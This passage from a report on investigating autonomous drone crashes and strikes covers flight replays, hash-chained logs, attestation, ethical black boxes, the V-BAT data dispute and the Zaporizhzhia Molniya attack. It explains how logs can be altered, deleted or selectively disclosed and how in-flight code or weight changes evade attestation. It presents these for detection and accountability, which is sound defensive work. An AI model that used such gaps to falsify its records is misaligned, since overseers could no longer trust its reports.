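In stable flight the autopilot corrects small differences, so a replay can stay close to the original for a long time. When flight is unstable, small differences grow: if the gap between replay and reality doubles every two seconds, one centimetre becomes ten metres in 20 seconds. A replay is therefore likely to be least accurate just before a crash, the part investigators care about most.

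Investigators can run the replay many times with slightly different wind and timing. If the drone crashes in 95 of 100 runs with the altered setting and in 3 of 100 without it, the setting very probably mattered. If the numbers are 60 and 45, the replays are weak evidence that the setting mattered in this particular crash.

### The YFQ-42A crash

In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed. General Atomics built this uncrewed jet as a prototype for a US Air Force programme of drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), David Alexander, the president of the company's aircraft division, blames a glitch in a new high-performance autopilot designed for the prototype.

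Alexander's company has the best access to the design and the data. It also has an interest in how the public sees the fault, so his statement is not an independent finding. An independent report would need to show how the investigators ruled out other causes.

Telemetry, the data that an aircraft sends to the ground during flight, can provide much of that evidence even if the crash destroys the computers on board. Investigators can use it to tell an autopilot fault from a mechanical one if it includes the autopilot's commands and the positions of the control surfaces. If the autopilot commanded a steep dive and the surfaces followed, they should examine the software and the sensors that feed it. If the surfaces moved without a command, they should examine the machinery. They could also run the recorded sensor readings through the same version of the autopilot on the ground to see whether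 it gives the same commands.

In MAYDAY, Kim and colleagues assumed that ArduPilot's control method was sound and that only the code could be wrong, which is reasonable for a method that has flown on many drones. In a new autopilot, the method itself may be wrong. The program could then do exactly what its engineers intended and still crash the aircraft, and a search through the code would find no mistake.

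## Whether the records can be trusted

When an autopilot fails, the only log of the failure often comes from the computer that was running the autopilot. A fault or intruder that disrupted the flight may also have corrupted the log. Replaying the flight will not reveal the corruption, because the replay uses the same data.

Records can mislead investigators in four ways, and each calls for a different check.

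| Problem | Example | What may reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | The log stops four seconds before impact | Numbered entries, a second recorder |
| Mistaken | Spoofing put the logged position five kilometres off | Radar, or landmarks in the camera picture |
| Altered | Someone changed "command rejected" to "command accepted" after the crash | A hash of the log that somebody else kept |
| Selectively disclosed | The owner releases the minute before an attack but not the minute after | A list of the records that should exist |

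A gap in a log is ambiguous, because either a crash or a person could have caused it. Selective disclosure is the hardest to detect, since every record the owner releases may be genuine. Cryptography works well against alteration and exposes some deletions, but it cannot correct a false reading or make an owner hand over a log.

### Proving which software a device loaded

Attestation is a device's cryptographically signed report of the software it has loaded. It relies on measured boot, which runs whenever the device starts and uses a cryptographic hash, a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same output.

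1. A small program in memory that nobody can alter runs first. It hashes the next program, the bootloader, and sends the result to a security chip. This hash is the bootloader's measurement.
2. The chip holds a register that starts at zero and that no software can set directly. The chip only updates it, by the rule new value = *H*(old value || measurement), where *H* is the hash and || joins the two pieces of data.
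3. The bootloader starts, and measures the operating system before running it. The operating system does the same for the flight software. Designers can add the AI model's weights and the stored mission.
4. The base sends the drone a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs this number together with the register's value, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The base checks the signature and compares the value with the one it expects from its own copies of the software.

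With three components, the register goes from 0 to *R*₁ = *H*(0 || *m*₁), then *R*₂ = *H*(*R*₁ || *m*₂) and *R*₃ = *H*(*R*₂ || *m*₃). If someone has altered the operating system, *m*₂ changes, and so do *R*₂ and *R*₃. Malicious software that is already running cannot hide this, because it would have to find a measurement that turns the current value into the expected one. The random number stops an intruder from resending an old report.

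Measured boot does not block altered software, but a related method, secure boot, loads only software with an approved signature. That is sensible on the ground, but if secure boot blocks a drone's flight software after a restart in the air, the drone will fall unless it has a clean spare copy.

A correct value identifies the software but doesn't show whether it works. The ArduPilot versions that accepted a dangerous gain would have passed attestation. The measurements are also taken at start-up, so if an intruder exploits a bug 40 minutes into the flight and changes the program in memory, the register keeps its old value and the chip will still sign it. The same applies to an AI model that changes its own weights in flight.

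Attestation also does not cover the sensors. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) notes that the security features of ROS 2, which is widely used robot software, protect messages from forgery and tampering in transit but do not check that the data match the robot's physical state. A spoofed position can therefore reach the base with a valid signature.

The register returns to zero when the computer restarts, so a report made after starting the drone on the workbench describes that startup, not the one before the flight. To know what the drone was running in flight, a crew has to request a report before launch and after every restart in the air, and keep those reports at base.

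### Chaining a log

A similar calculation can protect a log. For each entry *i*, the computer also stores *h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i*−1) || entry(*i*)), so each value depends on all the entries so far. Take a short log from an invented flight:

| Entry | Time | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Link lost |
| 2 | 14:02:20 | Turned for home |
| 3 | 14:02:31 | Link restored, command to circle rejected |
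| 4 | 14:02:40 | Left permitted area |
| 5 | 14:02:55 | Engine stopped |

If someone changes "rejected" to "accepted" in entry 3, the stored values *h*(3), *h*(4) and *h*(5) are no longer correct. But the formula is public, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate those three values and leave a consistent chain with a false entry in it. Investigators can detect this only if they have a copy of *h*(5), or another value from entry 3 onwards, that the person could not alter.

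Deleting entries 4 and 5 is even easier. The first three entries still form a valid chain, and nothing in it shows that it was once longer. If the base had received *h*(5) and the entry's number, investigators would know that two entries were missing, though not what they contained.

The drone should therefore send the latest value to base regularly. Sending 32 bytes every ten seconds takes about 26 bits per second, which even a very poor link can carry. This protects all records up to the last value that arrived. If the link fails, an intruder who then takes over the computer could rewrite everything recorded after that value.

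Changing the key after every entry closes most of that gap, and it also suits a drone launched without any link. Before launch, the crew load a secret key *k*(1) and keep a copy. The drone uses *k*(*i*) to calculate an authentication code for entry *i*, then replaces the key with *k*(*i*+1) = *H*(*k*(*i*)) and erases the old one. An intruder who gets in just before entry 500 finds *k*(500) but cannot work backwards to *k*(499), so the base will notice any change to an earlier entry. The intruder can still delete entries 450 to 499 but cannot write valid replacements, so the log must either end at entry 449 or have entries missing. A log that ends early looks like the result of a crash unless radar shows that the drone flew on after the last entry.

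None of this guarantees that the entries are accurate. If faulty software records that it rejected a command it never received, the chain preserves the false entry.

### Flight recorders for robots

Airliners deal with part of the problem by carrying a separate recorder, and several researchers have proposed the same for robots. In 2009 Mokhov, whose language for testing theories of a crash appeared in the previous section, proposed a version he called "self-forensics". Extra components would monitor each part of an aircraft and log any anomalies. He wanted designers to be able to duplicate these components in case one failed, and to adjust the level of detail so that logging did not fill the downlink.

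Mokhov (2009), in *The Role of Self-Forensics in Vehicle Crash Investigations and Event Reconstruction*, applied the idea to road vehicles. A vehicle would log in more detail when its speed or temperature passed a threshold, and could send a copy of the log elsewhere by radio in case a crash destroyed the original. Mokhov says that recording must not be optional for military vehicles, but concedes that it probably can't be an absolute requirement, partly because of cost. He also says that the manufacturer or an outside agency must certify the recorder, so that manufacturers cannot evade incriminating evidence. Only certification by an outside agency would do much to prevent that.

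Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal, *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), has come closer to practical use. Their recorder would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal data. They call it ethical because they think it is irresponsible to deploy robots among people without such a recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that if the recorder also stored the steps of a robot's ethical reasoning, investigators could discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That may be true of a program that follows written rules, but it is much less likely to be true of a neural network, because a record of the network's internal numbers does not explain what they mean.

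*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents version 0.1 of a draft standard for data recorders on social robots. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot. Each record includes both the robot's time and the recorder's, which helps investigators align the two clocks. However, the draft makes much of the important content optional, including camera frames, the commanded and actual positions of motors, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, so a robot could comply and still record little that investigators could use.

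Its security is also too weak for a military platform. Each record ends with a checksum from a non-cryptographic hash. This catches accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match. The recorder also overwrites its oldest records when it is full. A recorder that holds 36,000 records and writes ten a second keeps only the last hour. If a drone boat rejects a command and then idles for two hours with its recorder running, the record of the rejection will be gone. Stopping the overwriting as soon as the boat detects a fault would prevent this. The draft does not cover the recorder's hardware, so it sets no requirement for surviving a crash.

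Tests so far have been modest. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) mentions model recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. In a later trial, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident with a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers investigated it by interviewing the people involved and comparing their accounts with the recorder's data. The trial tested the procedure, but nobody in it had a strong reason to tamper with the data. Road vehicles are further ahead, with an IEEE standard for event recorders that was published in 2004 and revised in 2021.

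### Recording what a person did

A log entry that reads "operator confirmed, 14:03:08" shows only that someone using that operator's login pressed a button. To judge the person's part in what followed, investigators need to know what the screen displayed, what options it offered, what command the person gave, and when each happened.

Suppose the operator confirmed a target at 14:03:08. If the station displayed it at 14:03:07.2, the operator had 0.8 seconds, which is enough to press a button but hardly enough to examine a picture. If it appeared at 14:02:20, the operator had 48 seconds. Even that may not have helped if the picture was frozen, so the record should also include the age of the data on the screen. It should include the operator's options too, because confirming means less if the screen offered no way to wait, or if the attack would have gone ahead anyway when a timer ran out.

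The record also has to include the platform's mode. In Hawley's account of the April 2003 Patriot shootdown, an officer ordered the launchers prepared, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. Someone who saw only the order and the launch in the log would probably think the officer had decided to fire.

Operators have a personal interest in such records because they may be blamed for failures they did not fully control. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites this problem, known as a "moral crumple zone", and notes that aviation keeps safety investigations separate from blame so that staff will speak openly. Armed forces cannot copy this completely, because an unlawful attack requires a criminal investigation, but they can store the display record where neither the operator nor the operator's commander can edit it.

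Recording the screen as video takes a lot of space. Storing the data that the station received and the version of the software that drew the display takes less. Occasional screenshots can show whether a display rebuilt from these records matches what was on the screen.

### Bandwidth, secrecy and capture

Full recording produces far more data than most military links can carry. *Boxi* (2025) describes a research sensor rig for robots that records about 25 gigabytes in ten minutes, which would take about 333 megabits per second to send live. Most of that data comes from the cameras. The motion sensors, status reports and diagnostics produce more than 100 megabytes, or at least 1.3 megabits per second. A drone could keep the pictures on board, send a summary of its status when the link allows, and always send the chain values, which are tiny. The base could then check the pictures if somebody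 recovers them, but it could not reconstruct lost pictures from the chain values.

Armed forces may also object that logs reveal tactics and the limits of their sensors. But the chain values reveal almost nothing if the drone adds a random number to each entry before hashing it. Without that number, an enemy might guess a short entry such as "weapon armed", hash it and see whether the result matches.

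Chaining also lets an owner disclose part of a log. Suppose an outside inspector already holds *h*(60). The owner can hand over *h*(49) and entries 50 to 60, and the inspector can check them by recalculating *h*(60), without reading the rest of the log. The inspector should choose the period, because the owner could pick a harmless one.

A captured drone is a harder problem, because an enemy with a good laboratory might extract its signing key and forge reports in its name, even if encryption keeps the log secret. Each drone needs its own signing key, just as it needs its own storage key, and the base should reject anything signed with that key after losing the drone. A drone that has to keep radio silence cannot send chain values, so its crew would have to rely on the changing key.

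### The V-BAT dispute

All these methods assume that somebody other than the manufacturer checks the result. Shield AI, a US company, makes the V-BAT, a military drone that takes off and lands vertically. *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, a Reuters investigation by Jeans from June 2026, reports that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet over the previous 18 months, according to two people with knowledge of the matter.

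The company did not comment on those crashes. It said its customers had had only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025, and such mishaps are common for a drone like this. Both counts could be right, since they cover different aircraft. Calculating a crash rate for either fleet would require the hours it flew in the same period, but Shield AI's figure of 18,000 flight hours goes back to 2019.

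Some of the evidence comes from outside Shield AI. Fire records and emergency crews support the report of a crash in Texas that burned more than 40 acres, and Reuters saw two videos of a V-BAT crash-landing on a runway in Portugal. This is good evidence that those drones crashed, but it does not show why. Shield AI produces and reviews the mishap reports itself.

Jacob Miller, a former product manager, alleges that Shield AI falsified or removed data in those reports to "create a falsely favorable narrative". According to his whistleblower complaint to the US Department of Labor, the revised data helped the company win contracts with the US Navy's aviation command and with Greece, Japan, Norway, Taiwan and Ukraine. Shield AI says it believes his claims "lack merit" and that it will defend itself. Ukraine declined to comment, and the other buyers did not respond. Reuters reviewed the complaint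 but does not report seeing an altered record.

Miller may have been well placed to know. In a separate lawsuit, reported by Claims Journal (2026), he says he sat on the company's Mishap Review Board until his complaints about aircraft safety led to his removal. But he has a personal stake in the case.

His account of a near collision in July 2025 has more support. Two people told Jeans that during a test, a V-BAT failed to detect a small Cessna carrying an employee's young son, and that the Cessna had to steer away. The lawsuit also alleges that the child was injured and that the company refused to report the incident, but the published accounts give no other source for those details.

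Miller also alleges that Shield AI told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously in a test when a person was piloting it. A log of the control station's commands could settle this if Greece had received a hash of the log on the day of the test.

The records matter beyond the V-BAT because Shield AI's larger X-BAT is due to use the same flight controls, according to a company presentation that Reuters reviewed. In *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months*, Williams reported in October 2026 that the US Navy was adding $150 million for the X-BAT's development. A buyer that is funding development could require the company to number every flight and to deposit the final hash of each log with an outside body the same day. A missing number would then reveal an undisclosed flight, and an altered log would no longer match its hash. A manufacturer could still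 write a misleading report about a genuine log, so the buyer's own engineers would have to read the logs.

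## Showing whether a weapon chose its own target

Investigators who recover an enemy's drone cannot get the logs from its owner, so they rely on the wreck, the damage, and any reports from witnesses and radio monitors. Ukrainian officials used this kind of evidence to conclude that a Russian drone's software had chosen the target in an attack that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

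### The strike on 6 July

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap attack aircraft made of plywood and simple parts, which a pilot normally flies by radio. Three days before the strike, Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio expert who had inspected the V2U drones. He said Russia was now using an autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers there.

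The New York Times published the fullest investigation on 24 August, and several outlets have summarised it. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that they were heading for a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit its wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

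Reports from the day of the strike differ on the casualties. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reports two dead, nine wounded and a drone that hit the grounds of the petrol station. Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* gives one dead and ten wounded, and reports that Russian drones had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning, so some early reports may have combined several strikes. The place of impact matters because, if the drone hit the wall before its software had recognised anything at the station, it was still flying toward a place people had chosen.

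According to most accounts, people chose the station, and the software reportedly chose only what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks. Hindustan Times writes more loosely that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. The stored mission would show which description is right, but nobody has published it.

### Which drone the evidence came from

Ukrainian officials had four main findings, and the link to the fatal drone is stronger for some than for others.

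| Finding | Link to the fatal drone |
| --- | --- |
| No radio transmissions | Direct, since it covers the whole group of about six |
| No antenna for contact with an operator | Unclear, since investigators examined several wrecks |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | Officials say the fatal drone had one, but the photographs show two others |
| Terrain images and code naming types of target | The summaries disagree |

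The computers were unencrypted, so investigators could view the terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and the code, which they said listed what the drone had been trained to attack. Reports differ on where the images and code came from. Meduza writes that they came from "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which could mean any of several drones. Tom's Hardware attributes them both to computers from this attack and to intact test drones. The Insider, an investigative news site, writes that the Jetsons were in the wreckage of "other Russian drones".

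These versions may all be partly right. Some of the AI-equipped drones in the attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so a readable computer "from this attack" could have come from one that flew beside the fatal drone. It would still be good evidence, because a crew launching six drones at one petrol station probably loaded the same software on all of them. Code from a drone that Russia tested weeks earlier is weaker evidence about this flight.

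Only part of this has outside confirmation. Before the New York Times investigation, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed the chip in a recovered Molniya. Nvidia has since identified the computers in the newspaper's photographs as Jetson Orins, but the reading of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees the attack. Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case on the day of the strike but do not appear to have published a forensic report.

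### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known earlier claim of an autonomous attack concerns fighting near Tripoli in March 2020. It comes from a report that the UN Panel of Experts on Libya sent to the Security Council with its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage. The panel wrote that convoys and retreating soldiers loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

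This passage describes what the weapon could do. The word "or" leaves unclear which of the listed weapons made any given attack, and a weapon that doesn't require a link may still have been using one. KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, can fly under manual control or autonomously. A second passage, quoted in Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, refers to "continual harassment" of the retreating troops, which it also attributes to both kinds of weapon together. Neither passage identifies a particular autonomous attack or a person who died in one. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) therefore describes a "possible use" of such weapons and notes that the panel did not say for certain that they killed anyone.

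Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reports that the manufacturer denied the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously at all. The company knows its product best, but after the UN report it also had a strong reason to deny the claim. The Zaporizhzhia evidence is much better, because a drone with no antenna cannot have been under ordinary radio control, whatever else its software could do.

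The evidence in a third case comes from people who say they carried out the attack. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) retells a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone maker confirmed sending ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died. A manufacturer involved in a test can know which mode its drones were in, while outsiders have to infer it, but the manufacturer also sells drones and may benefit from the story. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the Zaporizhzhia case the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Her claim could be true even if the Bakhmut report is accurate, because it covers only civilians killed by Russian drones.

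### Weighing three explanations

Suppose investigators consider three explanations for the fatal flight: a person piloted the drone remotely (R), the drone flew itself to a fixed point that its crew had stored (F), or its software searched the camera picture and chose a target by type (A). Many drones on both sides let an operator pick a target on the screen, then home in on it automatically for the last few seconds. Such flights count as R because the operator needs a link to see and pick the target.

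Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change the investigators' confidence in each explanation. They give each explanation a starting probability and multiply it by the explanation's likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. They then divide each result by the sum of all the results, so that the final probabilities add up to one. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

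| | Start | Likelihood of no antenna | Result | Likelihood of target-type code | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | 0.6 | 0.02 | 3% | 0.2 | 2% |
| F | 0.3 | 1 | 73% | 0.1 | 24% |
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 24% | 0.95 | 75% |

For the first step, the products are 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. They add up to 0.412, and 0.1/0.412 is about 24%. The second step multiplies those products by the likelihoods of finding the code, which gives 0.0024, 0.03 and 0.095, and 0.095 is about 75% of their total. (The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

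The missing antenna almost rules out a pilot, but it doesn't help distinguish F from A because neither needs a link. At that point, F is still three times as likely as A. The code is 9.5 times as likely under A as under F, so it makes A more likely than F. If the Russians had encrypted the computers well, the investigators could not have read the code, and the probability of A would have stayed at 24%.

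The second step assumes that the two findings are independent once we know which explanation is true, which is doubtful for F. A drone with no link and no satellite navigation has to find its way by comparing camera pictures with stored ones, so it needs a capable computer. Engineers who have put one in may well install the same software package, including target recognition, on every drone. The table should therefore use the chance of finding target code in a fixed-point drone *that has no antenna*, which could be far higher than 0.1.

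The radio silence raises a similar problem. Multiplying by another 0.02 for it would be wrong, because a drone with no radio cannot transmit anyway. The silence still matters if the antenna evidence comes only from other wrecks, because it then connects the fatal drone to them.

Other reasonable inputs give quite different answers.

| Change to the calculation | R | F | A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
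| None | 2% | 24% | 75% |
| A piloted drone has no antenna in 20% of cases | 16% | 20% | 64% |
| Starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| In one case in ten, investigators would report target code whether or not it was there | 2% | 37% | 61% |
| Fixed-point drones carry the target code as often as A does (0.95) | 1% | 75% | 25% |

The second row allows for drones that a pilot flies through a fibre-optic cable. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's warning that Russia was already testing a cable-guided Molniya, and the Institute for the Study of War says Russian developers are fitting cables to cheaper drones to reach farther. Such a drone would emit no radio signal, but it would carry a spool and trail kilometres of glass fibre. None of the accounts mentions either at Zaporizhzhia, so 20% is probably too high.

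The third row reflects Beskrestnov's report of mass use in the city. He recognised the new version partly by its missing antenna, so an investigator who raises the starting probability of A because of his report and then multiplies by the likelihood of no antenna is partly counting the same evidence twice.

The 0.2 likelihood of finding target code on a piloted drone matters much less. Lenta.ru's *В Минобороны Украины описали новую разработку России словами «противник прогрессирует»* (2026) quotes Beskrestnov on a target-recognition module he found between the camera and the radio modem of a captured Molniya, so drones with a radio link can carry one too. But raising that likelihood to 0.5 would increase the final probability of R only from 2% to 5%, because the missing antenna already makes R so unlikely.

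The last row matters most. If every drone in the series carries the code, finding it leaves F and A at the same three-to-one odds as after the missing antenna. The conclusion that the drone chose its own target therefore depends heavily on how many fixed-point Molniyas carry target code, a figure the published accounts do not include.

### What the code leaves open

Code for recognising types of target shows what a drone could do, but its crew may have switched that function off. In a hypothetical but realistic design, the mission file holds a route, an end point, and a setting for what to do there. If the setting is "direct", the drone dives at the end point. If it is "search", the drone looks within 200 metres for an object on its list and dives at the end point if it finds none. The program is the same in both cases. Even the "search" setting does not prove that the software chose the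 target, since the drone may have found no match.

Beskrestnov's description of the autonomous Molniyas fits the "search" setting. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he says that they navigate by camera, fly to a designated point and then find the target they need. He says they usually run YOLOv5, an object-recognition program. This makes A more plausible for the whole series, but he was speaking the day after the strike and describing how the drones work in general.

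To establish the mode on one flight, investigators need that drone's mission file and, ideally, a log of its last seconds. If the log shows that the model output the label "propane tank" and the drone changed course toward the tank half a second later, A is close to certain. If the drone flew straight at its stored end point and the log shows no detections, F is close to certain. An explosion that destroys the drone's storage will usually destroy both records. Investigators can still recover mission files from the drones that failed to explode, and six such files with the setting at "search" would be strong evidence that the missing file had the same setting.

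At Zaporizhzhia, the flight path alone would have been weak evidence of whether the drone chose its own target. The crew sent it to a petrol station, whose tanks do not move, so they could have taken the tanks' position from a satellite photograph and stored it as the end point. A drone flying to that point would have approached in nearly the same way as one searching for tanks. The path is more informative when the target arrived after launch, because a stored point cannot explain why a drone with no link to its crew would turn and follow a moving lorry.

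Ukraine's defences might also provide evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheeting would not affect a drone flying to a stored position, provided it navigates by larger features such as roads. If drones without a link to an operator kept hitting bare tanks but began to miss covered ones, this would suggest that their software had been choosing the tanks. The comparison would have to exclude piloted drones, because sheeting can fool a person too. It would show how such drones behave in general, but could not settle what one of them did on 6 July.

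As with the V2U, the computer alone does not show who chose the target. The same doubt may soon apply to Russia's Lancet attack drone. The Kyiv Post reports, citing Ukrainian intelligence, that an operator guides the Lancet in real time but that Russia is trying to add autonomous targeting with Jetson-based modules.

### Records that could prove a person decided

Hindustan Times points out that a drone whose operator picks the target and one that picks its own can share the same airframe, camera and computer. An agreement that bans only drones that pick their own targets would depend on evidence like that from Zaporizhzhia, which investigators would probably recover only from wreckage after an attack. Russia can easily deny them that evidence by encrypting the drones' storage. Euromaidan Press reports that one intercepted Molniya already carried a separate explosive circuit that destroys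 the drone if someone opens its top cover.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a different source of evidence in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A state that used a weapon would have to be able to show that a person decided to attack. For each engagement, it would keep a sealed record of what the responsible operator saw and ordered. If an attack looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against its hash, which would reveal any later changes.

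This shifts the burden of proof to the state, which would have to explain any failure to produce a valid record. Outsiders would no longer have to show from burnt circuit boards that a machine chose the target. It also matters less whether the drone survives, because a control station far from the explosion can keep the record.

Armed forces would object, as they might to logs, that the records reveal secrets. For attacks that nobody questions, the state would deposit only a hash, protected by a random number as in a log chain. These hashes would take up little space. Beskrestnov told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, and at 32 bytes each, the hashes for that many flights would total less than a megabyte. Secrecy would remain a problem for the attacks that inspectors do examine, which would often be the ones a state most wants to hide. Inspectors could view those records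 on the state's premises without taking copies, but they would still see any secrets in them.

Forgery is harder to prevent because a false record can have a valid hash. A state could have a soldier press "confirm" for every target the software proposes, or write a program to press it. Requiring the hash within minutes of the attack would leave less time to invent a record, but it would not stop a state that generates false records automatically.

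Evidence from outside the record would expose some forgeries. If a record shows a pilot steering by radio until impact, but the wreck has no antenna and radio monitors detected no signal, the record is false or the pilot was using a cable. The Zaporizhzhia findings would be more useful for exposing forgeries than for proving what the software did, because they would only need to contradict a specific claim.

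Checking records at random would also help. Suppose a state has forged one record in 20 and inspectors can recognise every forgery. If they examine *n* records at random, the chance of finding at least one forgery is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which reaches 95% at 59 records. If they recognise only half of the forgeries, they need 119. But sampling the deposited records cannot reveal an attack that the state never recorded. To detect such an attack, inspectors would have to start from a crater or a wreck and ask for the matching record.

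The scheme works poorly for drones without a communications link, because the control station has nothing to record after launch. The state could instead seal the mission file, which holds the stored end point and the "search" or "direct" setting. Inspectors could then compare the end point with the place of impact. If a drone that can navigate to within 20 metres hit a lorry 300 metres from the stored point, something other than that point probably guided it. If it hit a propane tank at the stored point, the comparison would not show whether the drone had chosen the tank itself, and inspectors would have to trust that the sealed file was the one on board. Attestation could provide better evidence that the files matched if the drone signed a report of its software and mission file just before launch, but the state would still control the signing keys.

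A treaty could avoid much of this by banning something easier to see, such as any armed drone that has no working link to its operator during its attack. Investigators can look for an antenna or a cable spool even when they cannot read its computer, but the rule would miss a drone that carries a radio and chooses its target without using it. The rule would also prohibit weapons that fly to a fixed point their crew chose, as many cruise missiles do, and few armed forces would give those up.

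## What treaties and military rules require

No treaty in force specifically regulates autonomous weapons, but since 1907 international law has limited weapons that nobody controls. The early rules concern mines, which keep working after the people who laid them have left.

### Mines that have to disarm themselves

The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans laying unanchored automatic contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. The hour starts when control ends, which may be later than when the mine enters the water. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss.

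The convention covers only mines at sea that explode when a ship touches them. It leaves out mines that react to a ship's magnetism or noise, and mines that someone on shore sets off by cable. It applies only between its parties, and only if every country fighting in the war is a party. Its influence is wider, because in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state that lays mines without warning breaches the humanitarian principles behind the convention.

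An explosive drone boat that has lost its link can be as dangerous to passing ships as a drifting mine, but the convention does not clearly cover it. A one-hour limit would also be far too long for an aircraft. In an hour, a mine in a two-knot current drifts less than four kilometres, while a drone at 100 metres per second flies 360 kilometres.

Amended Protocol II, agreed in 1996, sets similar rules on land. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. The protocol's strictest timing rules are for anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. Each of these mines must have a self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up, and a self-deactivation mechanism, which makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, permanently runs out.

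The protocol's Technical Annex allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 to still function as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 1,000 mines and 100 remain after 30 days, the maximum allowed, the backup must disable at least 99 of them by day 120. The annex sets no figure for the 90 days in between, when all 100 could still be active.

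These are design standards, and the number of mines that still work in a real minefield can differ. If each mine independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of still working on day 120, there is a 26% chance that two or more mines in a field of 1,000 will still work that day. Deactivated mines still contain explosive, and a person who finds one cannot easily tell that it no longer works.

For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires these mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and gives no figures. Parties to the 1997 Ottawa Convention have given up anti-personnel mines altogether.

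Amended Protocol II also requires armed forces to keep records. For scattered mines, they must record the estimated location, number, types, date and time of laying, and self-destruction periods. They must store copies at a level of command where the records will be safe, and share the information after the fighting so that others can clear the mines. The records show where mines may remain, but not why a particular mine exploded.

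### The Pentagon's directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, comes closer to covering the platforms in the earlier sections. It is internal policy, which the Pentagon can change without a vote in Congress. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides remotely, or unarmed platforms. It would therefore not cover a runaway target drone like the Hellcat of 1956.

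Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no formal definition and does not require constant control of the weapon. In 2016 US diplomats described it as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. The vagueness is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defences and loitering munitions, but it makes a violation hard to prove.

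Other provisions are more specific.

**Time and area.** A weapon has to complete its attacks within the period and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it has to stop or get further input from the operator before continuing, so a drone without a communications link has to stop.

**Lost communications.** The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. Designers of such weapons for uncrewed platforms must ensure that the weapon does not choose new targets by itself if its communications link weakens or breaks. It may still attack targets that an authorised operator selected earlier. The rule does not cover fully autonomous weapons, which may keep choosing targets without a link as long as they stay within their other limits.

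**Deactivation.** Operators need clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive also requires a means to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

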